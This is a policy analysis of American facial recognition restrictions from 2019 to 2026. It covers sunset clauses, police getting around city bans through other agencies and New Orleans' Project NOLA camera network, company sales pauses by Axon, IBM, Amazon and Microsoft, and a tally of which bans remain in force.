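ACLU California Action (2024) celebrated this as the third straight defeat for a bill permitting police use and called for a prohibition instead. Its reasoning is defensible, because permissive rules can create users who then defend them. But the legislature had rejected or shelved a prohibition twice in the previous two years. Neither side could pass its own bill, and without new legislation, most police use faced no statewide restriction.

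New limits on other police cameras have been just as hard to pass. In 2026 California failed for the fifth year in a row to regulate license plate readers, although a bill had cleared the Senate, according to Abridged's *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows*.

### Baltimore

Baltimore's council passed its moratorium 13 to 2 in June 2021. The moratorium prohibited businesses and residents from obtaining or using facial recognition in the city, or using information from it. The police were exempt because the department was then legally a state agency, which the council could not regulate.

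Baltimore Beat, a local newspaper, reported that the police still lobbied hard against the moratorium, claiming that it kept them from acquiring technology that would help them solve murders. In 2022 the city recorded more than 300 homicides for the eighth year in a row. Councilmember Kristerfer Burnett wanted a permanent ban but could not persuade enough colleagues. "There isn't political will to maintain a permanent ban," he told the paper.

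According to the law firm Hunton, Baltimore's council took no action before the deadline, and the moratorium expired about a year and a half after it passed. Thirteen members had voted for the restriction, but none had to explain a vote to end it. In New Orleans that same year, council members who wanted to end the ban had to vote publicly for repeal. The rule for businesses in Portland, Oregon, had no end date and stayed in force.

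### What an end date buys

Despite this record, supporters of a restriction accept sunset clauses because the alternative may be no restriction at all. Suppose a permanent ban would last 20 years but has only a 10% chance of passing, while a three-year moratorium has a 90% chance. Even if nobody renews the moratorium, it would be in force for an expected 2.7 years, compared with two for the ban. Ting faced roughly this choice in 2019.

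Renewal can extend a moratorium considerably. If a moratorium runs for *T* years at a time and legislators renew it with probability *r* at each deadline, it lasts *T* / (1 − *r*) years on average. A three-year moratorium with a 50% chance of renewal lasts six years on average, and one with an 80% chance lasts 15. A permanent ban with a 5% chance of repeal each year lasts 20 years on average, and a three-year moratorium would need an 85% chance of renewal at every deadline to match it. The formula assumes that the chance of renewal stays the same, but it rarely does, because supporters usually pass a moratorium when attention is at its peak.

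The other argument for an end date is that it forces a review. Jacob Gersen, a legal scholar, argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that temporary laws suit problems legislators do not yet understand well, because legislators can act early and correct the law when they know more. Facial recognition was such a problem in 2019. In California the deadline produced a review, and staff found no evidence that the moratorium had harmed policing, but the Senate still let it expire. In Baltimore the deadline passed without a vote.

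Legislators can require a review without an expiry. A law could order a public report and a vote after three years, while leaving the restriction in force unless a majority votes to end it. That would preserve most of what Gersen values about temporary laws, and opponents of the restriction would again be the ones who need to win a vote. It would probably not have satisfied the senators in 2019, who objected to the length of the ban.

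### Which temporary laws last

Temporary laws usually stay in force. Between 1976 and 1981, 36 American states passed sunset laws that set end dates for government agencies, and most of the agencies survived their reviews. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act had an expiry date, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. Congress extended a tax credit for corporate research more than a dozen times after 1981 before making it permanent in 2015. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that legislators gain from such deadlines in the tax code, because the companies that benefit must lobby for each renewal.

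These laws are too different for a single renewal rate to cover them, but each had a beneficiary with staff, money and a reason to track the expiry date. The ten-year federal ban on assault weapons passed in 1994 is closer to a technology moratorium because its benefits were spread across the public. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, then defeated the whole bill. The ban expired that September without a vote in the House.

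A moratorium can also benefit an industry. In October 1998 Congress barred states and cities for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access or taxes that singled out online commerce. The states had a lot of revenue at stake and were well organized. Congress let the moratorium lapse for about a month in 2001 and for 13 months from November 2003, but restored it both times, the second time retroactively. It extended the moratorium again in 2007 and several times from 2014, then made it permanent in February 2016.

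Like Switzerland's moratorium on modified crops, the internet tax moratorium lasted past several deadlines, partly because an exception reduced the opposition. Congress let states that already taxed internet access in 1998 continue until 2020. The moratorium also had much stronger supporters than California's. Internet providers followed every deadline, and their customers would have seen a new tax on their monthly bills. In San Diego, most of the people whom officers would otherwise have scanned could not have known that California's moratorium had protected them.

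## Police searches that continued under the bans, 2019–2026

San Francisco and Austin kept their bans on facial recognition, but some of their officers got around them by asking other agencies to run searches. MacMillan (2024) reported in the Washington Post that Austin officers had received the results of at least 13 searches since the city's ban of June 2020. San Francisco officers had requested at least five since their city's ban took effect in July 2019. New Orleans police used live facial recognition for two years through a private camera network, although the 2022 ordinance that lifted the city's ban allowed only searches that began with a photograph.

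### Searches by request

After Austin's ban, the city's officers learned that police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles north, had access to Clearview AI, whose database contains billions of images copied from social media and other websites. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers emailed Leander police at least six times to ask for a search. In at least seven other cases, Leander police sent results without a clear request. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin officers passed his name around. Clearview forbids customers to share their access and said in 2023 that it would restrict the export of results, but this officer appears to have pasted the images into emails.

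Austin's council had tried to prevent this with a resolution that forbids city employees to use facial recognition or "information obtained" from it, unless the city manager approves an exception for imminent danger. That covers Leander's results whether or not anyone asked for them, but the city seems to have had no way of noticing them. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others* reports that the city said it had been unaware of the problem. The police department said it had never authorized the searches and would review them.

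The San Francisco Police Department (2023) told the city's Board of Supervisors about four search requests by two officers. One request covered two crimes, which is probably why MacMillan counts five searches. In May 2020 the first officer sent photographs from two robberies and an assault to a fusion center, an office where police agencies pool information. In June 2021 the second officer asked a fusion center, and then police in neighboring Daly City, for help with a stabbing. None of the searches produced a match. A San Francisco officer recognized the stabbing suspect after the department circulated his picture.

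The first officer may not have known the rule, because the department held no training on it until 14 months after it took effect. The second had less excuse, because all officers had been told in a January 2021 bulletin that the ban also covered information from outside agencies. A police spokesman admitted to MacMillan that the requests violated the ordinance. The city imposed no consequences, and the spokesman would not say whether the department had disciplined anyone.

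Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, says police commonly sent other agencies fliers with pictures of suspects, and an agency might then run a facial recognition search unasked and send back a name. The police department called this claim an "outlandish conspiracy theory". But The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* reports that one fusion center, the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, runs a search whenever it receives an identification request. In 2020 it sent San Francisco police a name after they circulated a bulletin about a gunman, although the police said several officers had already recognized him. A flier can therefore lead to a search even if nobody meant to evade the ban.

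### How much the bans let through

San Francisco's police had hardly used facial recognition before the ban, so the five later searches can't be expressed as a share of normal use. The police ran a trial between 2013 and 2017, according to TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*. They began a 90-day test of a mugshot search system in January 2019, according to Engadget's *San Francisco loosens facial recognition ban to allow newer iPhones* (2019), and switched it off when the test ended.

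MacMillan gives no count for Austin before its ban, so the best available comparison is with cities where searches were legal. The table compares Austin's known searches, averaged over the 21 months in which they took place, with official 2023 figures from New Orleans and Detroit.

| | Searches a year | Residents | Searches per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, banned | 7 | 980,000 | 8 |
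| New Orleans, allowed for violent crime | 19 | 364,000 | 52 |
| Detroit, allowed | 100 | 633,000 | 158 |

On these figures, Austin's police obtained searches at only 5% to 15% of the rate in cities that allowed them. But the count of 13 searches is a minimum, because it comes from public records and confidential sources and covers only one suburb. Police rarely mention facial recognition in their reports, and in most places prosecutors don't have to tell defendants about it. If the documents captured only one search in ten, Austin's true rate was nearly 80 per million, higher than the official rate in New Orleans.

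The evidence is firmer that the bans stopped officers from running searches themselves. A BuzzFeed investigation, cited by the local news site Open Vallejo, found that employees of more than 1,800 public bodies had used free trials of Clearview. Agencies in San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley, which all had bans, never tried it. Budgets don't explain the difference, since the trials were free, but police in cities that pass bans may be more cautious to begin with.

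### Project NOLA

Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded the nonprofit Project NOLA in 2009. Homes, businesses and churches host its roughly 5,000 cameras, which feed a control room on the University of New Orleans campus. The city pays nothing for them, but fees from local governments elsewhere supplied much of the group's $807,000 in revenue in 2023. Early that year Lagarde used an $87,000 bequest to buy cameras that could pick out people from about 700 feet away and match their faces. About 200 of the network's cameras can now do this, mainly in and around the French Quarter.

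The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed how police used the cameras. Lagarde had a database of more than 30,000 faces, drawn partly from mugshots, and chose whom the cameras looked for. When the software found a match, an app sent the person's name and location to the phones of officers, who went to make an arrest.

By December 2025 Lagarde's watch lists contained about 250 people and produced hundreds of hits on busy days, according to NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*. He told the television station WDSU that the system looked only for people with felony warrants or under court orders (Schirm, 2025), but he told NPR that he also tracked people on his own initiative if they seemed to be involved in serious crime.

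The alerts seem to have breached the 2022 ordinance's ban on general surveillance. They also bypassed its slower official process, in which at least two examiners at the state fusion center had to agree on a match. The police included none of the Project NOLA cases in their required reports to the council, and most of the arrest records the Post obtained did not mention facial recognition. At least four of the people arrested faced only nonviolent charges.

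By the Post's count, the official process in New Orleans had helped in one case that led to an arrest since October 2022, while Project NOLA claimed a role in at least 34 arrests since early 2023. Nobody can verify Project NOLA's figure, but if it is roughly right, most of the city's useful matches came through a channel the council knew nothing about. The council's reports made police use look rare because they covered only the official process, which detectives disliked. In Austin, by contrast, there were few known violations.

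District Attorney Jason Williams defended the alerts by comparing Lagarde to a neighbor who looks out the window and reports a crime. Rafael Goyeneche of the Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local watchdog, told Schirm that police had broken no law, because the ordinance let them use unrequested results from a system they did not control. Goyeneche's argument is plausible for unsolicited tips, but less so for officers who had installed an app to receive such tips.

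It fails in cases where police asked for help. In 2024 a detective sent Lagarde pictures of a man who had snatched a phone. Lagarde searched by clothing for a clearer image, then used facial recognition to suggest a name. Once police had a warrant, Lagarde added the man to the watch list, and a few days later the cameras detected him in the French Quarter. The police report credited Lagarde but did not mention facial recognition. A police sergeant told the Post that the detective had asked only for video.

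### The police chief's case and the ACLU's

Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in early April 2025, after a captain's review and about two months after the Post began requesting records. She still wanted the technology, and Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* quotes her telling the council, "We have seen the benefit of a real-time immediate alert." Her best example came in May, when ten inmates escaped from the city's jail. Schirm reports that Project NOLA identified two of them in the French Quarter within minutes of the public alert and that police soon caught both.

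An understaffed department has good reason to want a system that tells officers where a wanted person is. Lagarde said that after the pause, a woman wanted for sex trafficking appeared on his cameras seven times before police arrested her. Kirkpatrick wanted the city to run its own system, with rules against identifying people at protests. She told NPR that "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise". She had a point, since the council could at least order an audit of a watch list that its own police maintained.

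The ACLU (2025) objected that Lagarde compiled his watch list in secret, that police reportedly kept no records of the alerts, and that defendants could not challenge matches they did not know about. It urged the council to investigate and to restore the moratorium until the city adopted strong safeguards. It cited the case of Randal Reid, whom police arrested because of a false match in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. The case shows that a false match can lead to an arrest, but the match came from a still image, so it is not evidence of how often live cameras produce false matches.

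Schirm tested the system by walking around the French Quarter with Lagarde, who had added himself to the watch list. The cameras flagged him 74 times in 90 minutes. The result supports both sides, because it shows that the system can find a wanted person but also that it recorded one man's location about every 73 seconds on average, which is the kind of tracking the ACLU fears. The test did not measure how often the cameras flag the wrong person, a question Kirkpatrick said her department would review.

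### The attempt to legalize live recognition

Two council members, Oliver Thomas and Eugene Green, proposed an ordinance in 2025 that would have made New Orleans the first American city to formally authorize live facial recognition. *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025) reported that the ordinance covered missing people and 49 actual or attempted crimes, from murder to purse snatching. Police could have run their own system or contracted with Project NOLA. A supervisor would have had to approve every use, and police could not have arrested anyone based on a match alone. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025), written for the privacy group EPIC, argued that the city should respond to the violations by restoring the 2020 ban, not by giving police more authority.

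Immigration enforcement seems to have done more than privacy concerns to stop the proposal. The ordinance prohibited using the data against immigrants, but a Louisiana law that took effect on August 1, 2025, made it a crime for local officials to refuse requests from federal immigration authorities. That gave even people who accepted using cameras to find murderers a reason to oppose the ordinance. Council member JP Morrell planned to vote no because of the conflict with state law. The council postponed the vote several times, and Thomas, who was running for mayor, withdrew the ordinance on August 21, according to Action Network's *Stop Ordinance 35,137*. His campaign told Axios that it needed further study, including of the new state law.

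### After the pause

Kirkpatrick's pause stopped automatic alerts to city officers, but Project NOLA's staff kept telling them by phone, text and email where wanted people were. Lagarde calls these tips "unsolicited". In August 2025 he said state police and federal agencies, including the Drug Enforcement Administration, still received the automatic alerts.

Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, obtained emails showing that city officers were still sending Lagarde photographs as late as November 2025 so that he could locate suspects with facial recognition. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, reports for the ACLU that the department dismissed Wollenweber's complaint on the grounds that a request was not a "use" of the technology.

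Stanley infers that the practice probably continues, but concedes he has no proof. One email he quotes, in which Lagarde told a detective on November 5, 2025, that he had reactivated her account, is weaker evidence than it looks, because the account may have been for ordinary video. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* reports that Lagarde had cut off officers' remote access to the cameras in September because the department had given homicide footage to a television producer. He restored it after meeting Kirkpatrick on November 4, with live alerts still off. Access to ordinary video is a much less likely explanation for the emailed photographs.

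The council has not replaced the 2022 rules. Project NOLA's network was still operating in August 2026, according to Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*. The next month, New Orleans refused to join a $300 million federal grant program for high-tech policing (Ludwig 2026, *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police*). That refusal does not restrict Project NOLA, which does not depend on city money.

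### Gaps in the rules

Some bans explicitly permit outside help. Pittsburgh's 2020 ordinance exempts databases and programs that another government body operates. Council member Ricky Burgess voted for it under protest, saying the city already used facial recognition through the state and that the bill was "window dressing". The Markup examined 17 bans and found six cities, including Pittsburgh, where officials said police could still obtain results from other agencies or businesses. Another was Northampton, Massachusetts, where an ACLU lawyer disputed the police chief's reading and said the ordinance contained no such exception. The chief's reading will prevail in practice unless a court rejects it.

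Cities cannot regulate federal agencies, and local officers who serve on federal task forces can use federal tools. Local access to these tools is also expanding. Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, describes a Homeland Security plan to give local police the app that immigration agents use. An officer with that app could run a search without emailing a suburban colleague, so reporters would have no such email to find.

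Even strongly worded bans are weakly enforced. When New Orleans lifted its ban in 2022, the ACLU of Louisiana warned that nothing in the new rules would ensure that the public learned of violations or that victims had a remedy. The Project NOLA alerts then ran for two years before the press exposed them. San Francisco does allow lawsuits, and the watchdog group Secure Justice sued its police in 2024. According to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*, the group alleges more searches than the police admit and says the department failed for four years to submit 42 required policies on surveillance equipment. The group's director, who had helped write the ordinance, says the police ignored letters he sent before the lawsuit asking them to comply.

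### Counting a request as use

California's AB 1034, the 2023 bill that failed in the Senate, defined "use" of facial recognition to include an officer's request that another agency or other third party run it on the officer's behalf. Under that definition, New Orleans police could not have dismissed Wollenweber's complaint as they did, and sending each of the six emails from Austin would have been a violation, whether or not a match came back. A limit on AI training would need a similar clause to cover developers who hire someone else to do the training.

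AB 1034 would also have let people sue over violations, so enforcement would not have depended on police departments investigating themselves. But like the moratorium it was meant to restore, the bill covered only cameras that officers wear or carry. Another legislature could use the same definition in a broader ban.

Even then, the definition would not cover results that nobody requested, which may describe seven of Austin's 13. A rule against using any information from the technology does cover them, and Austin already had one. But an officer who has read a name cannot forget it. The officer can look the person up, notice a matching tattoo and build a case on that, and the defendant may never learn that there were grounds to sue. A rule for police also doesn't stop a private group from scanning the street. Portland, Oregon, restricts businesses too, but only in places open to the public.

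An audit would help more if it also covered whoever runs the searches. A state could require every agency to record who asked for each search, and an auditor could compare those records with what the requesting department had reported. An auditor would then have found the Austin officers' requests in Leander's records without a leak to the press. Lagarde says he already collects a case number for every facial recognition request from law enforcement, so New Orleans could check its own reports against his files. But Project NOLA is a private organization, and public records law does not require it to open them.

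## Company pauses on selling facial recognition, 2019–2026

A vendor that stops selling facial recognition to the police restricts every department at once, including those in cities that never passed a ban. Four American companies promised some version of this. Axon, the dominant American supplier of police body cameras, did so in June 2019 on the advice of its ethics board. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft followed within four days of one another in June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's death.

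| | What it promised to stop | Condition for ending | What it left out | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axon | Selling face matching on body cameras | None, only "at this time" | Research; other products | Field trial in December 2025 |
| IBM | Offering general-purpose facial recognition software | None | Systems built for one customer | British government contract in 2023 |
| Amazon | Police use of its face comparison | One year | Searches for missing people and trafficking victims | Extended indefinitely in 2021 |
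| Microsoft | Sales to US police departments | A national law grounded in human rights | Federal agencies; foreign police | Widened in 2024 |

### What the companies promised

Axon had a commercial reason to want facial recognition. Body cameras were getting cheaper, so the company was turning to software subscriptions, and Michigan Public (2018) reported that recognizing faces in real time could help sell the subscriptions. That year Axon set up an outside board to advise it on AI. The board could not veto a product, and most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited declined to join.

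The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) concluded that facial recognition was not reliable enough to justify using it on body cameras. The technology had to at least become far more accurate and work equally well across races, genders and other groups before the board would even consider whether body cameras should ever have it. The eleven members also wanted evidence of real benefits, and an open, democratic decision in each place that adopted the technology. They asked Axon to commit not to develop face matching at all, whether for its cameras or its evidence storage service.

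Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, promised only that Axon would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time", according to the statement quoted in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*. This left Axon free to continue its research and to change its mind. The Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019) described a firmer commitment, announcing that Axon had agreed to keep facial recognition off its products.

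On June 10, 2020, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its face-matching software, and said it hoped this would give Congress enough time to pass rules. Groups that search for missing children and trafficking victims could keep using the software. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* found that archived copies of Amazon's terms of service from June 26 onward limited the moratorium to police use of face comparison in criminal investigations, a qualification that was not in the original announcement.

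IBM told Congress on June 8 that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software and opposed using such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. IBM set no condition for returning to the market. Three days later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until a national law grounded in human rights governed its use.

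### Axon's trial in Edmonton

Axon's halt lasted almost six and a half years. It ended on December 3, 2025, when up to 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began wearing Axon cameras that compared faces with two watch lists. The Associated Press reported that one list held 6,341 people whom police had flagged as violent, armed or otherwise risky, and the other held another 724 people wanted on serious warrants.

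The software ran whenever an officer's camera was actively recording. It checked every face within 13 feet, and the police said they would delete images that matched nobody, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*. Officers received no alerts. Trained colleagues reviewed possible matches later, which Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) calls "Silent Mode". This kept officers from stopping people because of a false match. The trial could count how often officers had unknowingly stood near a flagged person, but it could not show whether an alert would have made them safer.

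In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) defended resuming on the grounds that the technology had become much more accurate, oversight frameworks were clearer and police still wanted it. He also cited a survey in which 78% of American adults thought it could help find missing people. He called the trial "early-stage field research" rather than a launch, and said deployment would follow only if the benefits outweighed the costs and risks.

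Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the ethics board, told the Associated Press that a pilot was a good idea in principle. He objected that this one lacked transparency and accountability and that local legislators had not debated it. "They found an agency willing to go ahead and they're just going ahead," he said. He also said Axon should publish the evaluations behind its claim of better accuracy.

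Friedman's view of the evidence is well supported. Independent tests show large improvements, but mostly on good photographs rather than body-camera footage. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. So by the company's own account, the software might still not meet the board's minimum condition for deployment, which was that it work equally well across races. Smith's best reply is that Axon had not deployed anything, and that nobody can measure performance on the street without testing it there.

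Edmonton's police commission reviewed the trial plan in September 2025 and raised no objection, but Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the required privacy assessment only on December 2, the day the police announced the trial. McLeod said that the police needed approval first and that the law made no exception for pilots. The police said they only had to submit the assessment (Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*). In April 2026, Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, called the project probably the riskiest police algorithm she had seen in Canada (Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026)).

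The police do not seem to have published any results. A "critical fault" stopped the matching for a week, and the police asked for three more weeks in January, though it is unclear whether they got them. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that in April 2026 the police commission was still expecting a report before any further step. In November, the R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026) described the trial at some length but gave no findings.

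Axon has announced no facial recognition product since, but it has built hardware that would make one easier. In 2019 the ethics board noted that battery life ruled out scanning faces continuously through a shift. Axon (2026) announced the Body 5 camera on October 24. It has 20% more battery life than its predecessor and 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models, meant for "current and future AI features". The features Axon named include live translation and a lens for scanning driver's licenses, but not face matching.

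### Who decides that the condition is met

The ethics board had planned to revisit facial recognition as the technology improved, but by 2025 it no longer existed in its original form. In June 2022, days after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced plans for a drone armed with a Taser. Friedman and most of the other members resigned in protest. The Associated Press counts eight resignations, while Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025) counts nine. Axon put the drone on hold and later formed a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which Smith says contributed to the Edmonton plans. Axon chose both the advisers who recommended the pause and those it consulted about ending it, and neither group could overrule the company.

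A promise to wait until a technology is ready leaves the company to decide what "ready" means. Suppose the software wrongly flags one face in every 10,000. If each officer records 100 faces a day, 50 officers will together get about one false alert every two days, and 1,000 will get ten a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an officer does after an alert, and may differ between a search for a missing child and one for an armed suspect. The board understood this and preferred to discuss false positives and false negatives for each use rather than "accuracy" in general. But it set no figure, so in 2025 Smith could call the software "significantly more accurate" without having to show that it had passed any test.

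Microsoft's condition is easier to check, because anyone can see whether Congress has passed a law, and it hasn't. But Microsoft would still judge whether a future law was sufficiently grounded in human rights, and it could help write that law. In early 2020 Microsoft backed a Washington State statute that allowed police to use facial recognition under certain rules, and the senator who sponsored it was a Microsoft employee. Promising to wait for legislation also gives a company a reason to lobby for a law it can accept.

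Amazon's one-year moratorium would have lapsed automatically on June 10, 2021, but that May the company extended it indefinitely without explanation. The ACLU (2021) welcomed the decision and pointed out that its campaign against Amazon's sales had begun more than two years before the pause. The extension removed the only date on which Amazon had to account for its decision, and the company has since been able to keep or end the moratorium for any reason.

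Companies could write better conditions for ending a pause. Axon might have promised to wait until an outside laboratory published error rates for moving body cameras that fell below a set maximum for each racial group, and until a city council had voted for the trial. But a fixed test can turn out to be the wrong one, as with Virginia's 98% standard, which set no limit on false positives. A company may also refuse to promise anything if outsiders will decide when it can return to the market. AI companies face the same choice when they promise to pause.

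These pauses lasted despite their loose conditions. Axon stayed out of facial recognition for longer than California's moratorium and Virginia's ban combined, and Amazon's one-year moratorium was still in its terms of service in early 2024. A company can extend a pause without a majority vote, and publicly ending one would attract the attention that most legislators avoid by letting a law expire.

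These promises also cost the companies little revenue. Microsoft said in 2020 that it was not selling facial recognition to American police departments. Amazon had few known police customers, IBM was a minor supplier, and Axon had no face-matching product to withdraw. Like Boston's police, the companies were mostly giving up something they did not have, so their record is weak evidence of how long a company would hold back a product that earned it billions.

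### Contracts outside the promises

In January 2024 the news site FedScoop found Amazon's Rekognition in a list of AI systems published by the US Department of Justice. The FBI was starting to use it in a program called Project Tyr to search images and videos for nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information". Amazon told Computer Weekly that "to suggest we have relaxed this moratorium is false", because Rekognition has many functions that do not involve faces and nothing in the list showed the FBI using it to compare faces.

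Amazon was right about the list. Customers need separate permissions to detect objects and to analyze faces, so the FBI could search for guns without using the restricted feature. But Computer Weekly had also asked whether the moratorium covered federal agencies at all, and whether Amazon had blocked the FBI's access to the face functions. Amazon's answer addressed neither question, and the FBI declined to comment. The terms of service forbid "police departments" to compare faces in criminal investigations, yet also require "law enforcement agencies" that use Rekognition in such investigations to disclose it publicly. On one reading, the FBI is a law enforcement agency but not a police department, so it would have to disclose this use but would not be barred from it.

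IBM's 2020 promise had a similar gap. In 2023 the company won a £54.7 million contract to build a system for Britain's Home Office that would match fingerprints and photographs for police and immigration officers. IBM said this was consistent with its promise because the system was not general-purpose software and could not scan crowds on video. That is a fair reading of the promise's wording, but few people who read in 2020 that IBM was leaving facial recognition would have expected it to take such a contract.

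Microsoft, by contrast, extended its rule in 2024 to the OpenAI models it sells through its cloud service, barring American police departments from using them for facial recognition. It also barred police anywhere in the world from using the models with body cameras to identify people in real time.

### Whether rivals filled the gap

Clearview AI did not pause, and it grew. In January 2020 it said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its service over the previous year, and by the end of 2021 it was claiming more than 3,100. The departure of Amazon, Microsoft and IBM does not necessarily explain the increase, because Clearview was clearly already spreading fast. BuzzFeed counted more than 1,800 public bodies that had tried it by February 2020, four months before those companies acted, though trials aren't strictly comparable with Clearview's own figures.

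The pauses also left little unmet demand, because specialist companies had long dominated the police market and kept selling. Edmonton's police bought their software for searching photographs from NEC, which supplies hundreds of law enforcement agencies worldwide, according to Edmonton Police Service's *Facial Recognition*. In 2026 police in Ottawa were preparing to use Idemia's software, at a cost of CA$1.26 million over five years (Biometric Update's *Ottawa police take first steps towards using Idemia facial recognition*). For searches that start from a photograph, the pauses probably affected a department's choice of supplier more than its ability to buy the software.

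In the body-camera market, by contrast, Axon could wait to add facial recognition without losing sales to a rival. Motorola Solutions, the other main supplier, told the Associated Press that it could add the technology to its cameras but had "intentionally abstained" from using it to pick out people proactively, though it did not rule out doing so later. California also forbade the practice until 2023.

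Sales by other companies eventually became part of Axon's case for resuming. Smith wrote that facial recognition "is already here", and that Axon picked Edmonton partly because its police had experience with the technology. They had gained that experience with NEC's software. Axon also didn't have to catch up on development, because the trial used an algorithm from the Israeli company Corsight AI, which had kept developing its software during Axon's pause.

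## Which restrictions survived, and the new limits of 2025–2026

Most of the restrictions on facial recognition that American cities and states passed between 2019 and 2021 are still in force. The repeals in Virginia and New Orleans and the expiries in California and Baltimore made news, but more than twenty other places left their rules unchanged.

### The count

Nobody keeps an official register of facial recognition bans. EFF lists 17 communities with them and asks readers to send in others. Innovation & Tech Today's *13 Cities Where Police Are Banned From Using Facial Recognition Tech* adds Alameda, California, and Jackson, Mississippi, and a timeline by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2023) adds Easthampton and Worcester. Austin, Baltimore and five states bring the total to 28. This total excludes laws that only set conditions on police searches, such as those Washington and Massachusetts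 passed in 2020.

| Place | Passed | Who may not use it | End date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | May 2019 | City departments | None | Narrowed |
| Somerville, Massachusetts | June 2019 | City departments | None | In force |
| Oakland, California | July 2019 | City departments | None | In force |
| California | October 2019 | Police, with officers' cameras | January 1, 2023 | Expired |
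| Berkeley, California | October 2019 | City departments | None | In force |
| Brookline, Massachusetts | December 2019 | Town departments | None | In force |
| Northampton, Massachusetts | December 2019 | City officials | None | In force |
| Alameda, California | December 2019 | City departments | None | In force |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts | January 2020 | City departments | None | In force |
| Springfield, Massachusetts | February 2020 | City departments | Unclear | Unclear |
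| Santa Cruz, California | June 2020 | City departments | None | In force |
| Austin, Texas | June 2020 | City employees | None | In force |
| Boston | June 2020 | City departments | None | In force |
| Easthampton, Massachusetts | July 2020 | City departments | None | In force |
| Portland, Maine | August 2020 | City departments | None | In force |
| Jackson, Mississippi | August 2020 | Police | None | In force |
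| Portland, Oregon | September 2020 | City bureaus; businesses in public places | No date | In force |
| Pittsburgh | September 2020 | Police, except through other governments | None | In force |
| Vermont | October 2020 | Police | None | Narrowed |
| Madison, Wisconsin | December 2020 | City departments | None | In force |
| New Orleans | December 2020 | City departments | None | Repealed in 2022 |
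| New York State | December 2020 | Schools | July 2022 at the earliest | Permanent since 2023 |
| Minneapolis | February 2021 | City departments | None | In force |
| Virginia | 2021 | Local and campus police | None | Repealed in 2022, back since July 2026 |
| King County, Washington | June 2021 | County departments | None | In force |
| Baltimore | June 2021 | Businesses and residents | December 31, 2022 | Expired |
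| Maine | June 2021 | State and local agencies | None | In force |
| Worcester, Massachusetts | December 2021 | City departments | None | In force |

New York's moratorium on facial recognition in schools was to last until July 1, 2022, or until the state's education commissioner authorized the technology, whichever came later. It had no sunset clause, so supporters never needed a majority to renew it. In September 2023 the commissioner banned the technology in schools outright. The shares below exclude Springfield, whose council passed what the ACLU of Massachusetts called a moratorium, because the measure's end date is unclear.

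| | No sunset clause (25 rules) | Sunset clause (2 rules) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 21 (84%) | 0 |
| In force but narrowed | 2 (8%) | 0 |
| Repealed, then back in force | 1 (4%) | 0 |
| Repealed | 1 (4%) | 0 |
| Expired | 0 | 2 (100%) |

For the smaller places, "in force" means only that nobody seems to have reported a repeal. Rules that are no longer in force tend to stay on published lists for a while, and EFF's list still includes New Orleans. If three small towns had quietly repealed their bans, the share in force without narrowing would fall from 84% to 72%. As a rough check, the Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) counted 23 local jurisdictions with such laws last December. That is about the number the table implies, although the association also counts laws that only regulate use.

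### What 27 rules can show

Four of the 27 rules ended at some point, including both with sunset clauses. If endings were random, the chance of that would be 4/27 × 3/26, or 1.7%, so the difference is probably not luck. But legislators did not attach the clauses at random. California's senators demanded one because support for the restriction was thin, and it might have ended anyway. Two cases are also too few to show how often renewal succeeds. Even if half of all such restrictions won renewal, both would expire a quarter of the time.

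The 25 rules without a sunset clause have been in force for a combined total of about 150 years, with two repeals. That is a repeal rate of 1.3% a year, close to the 1% for federal spending programs. The similarity is surprising because these rules, unlike spending programs, don't fund people who would then defend them. With only two repeals, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%.

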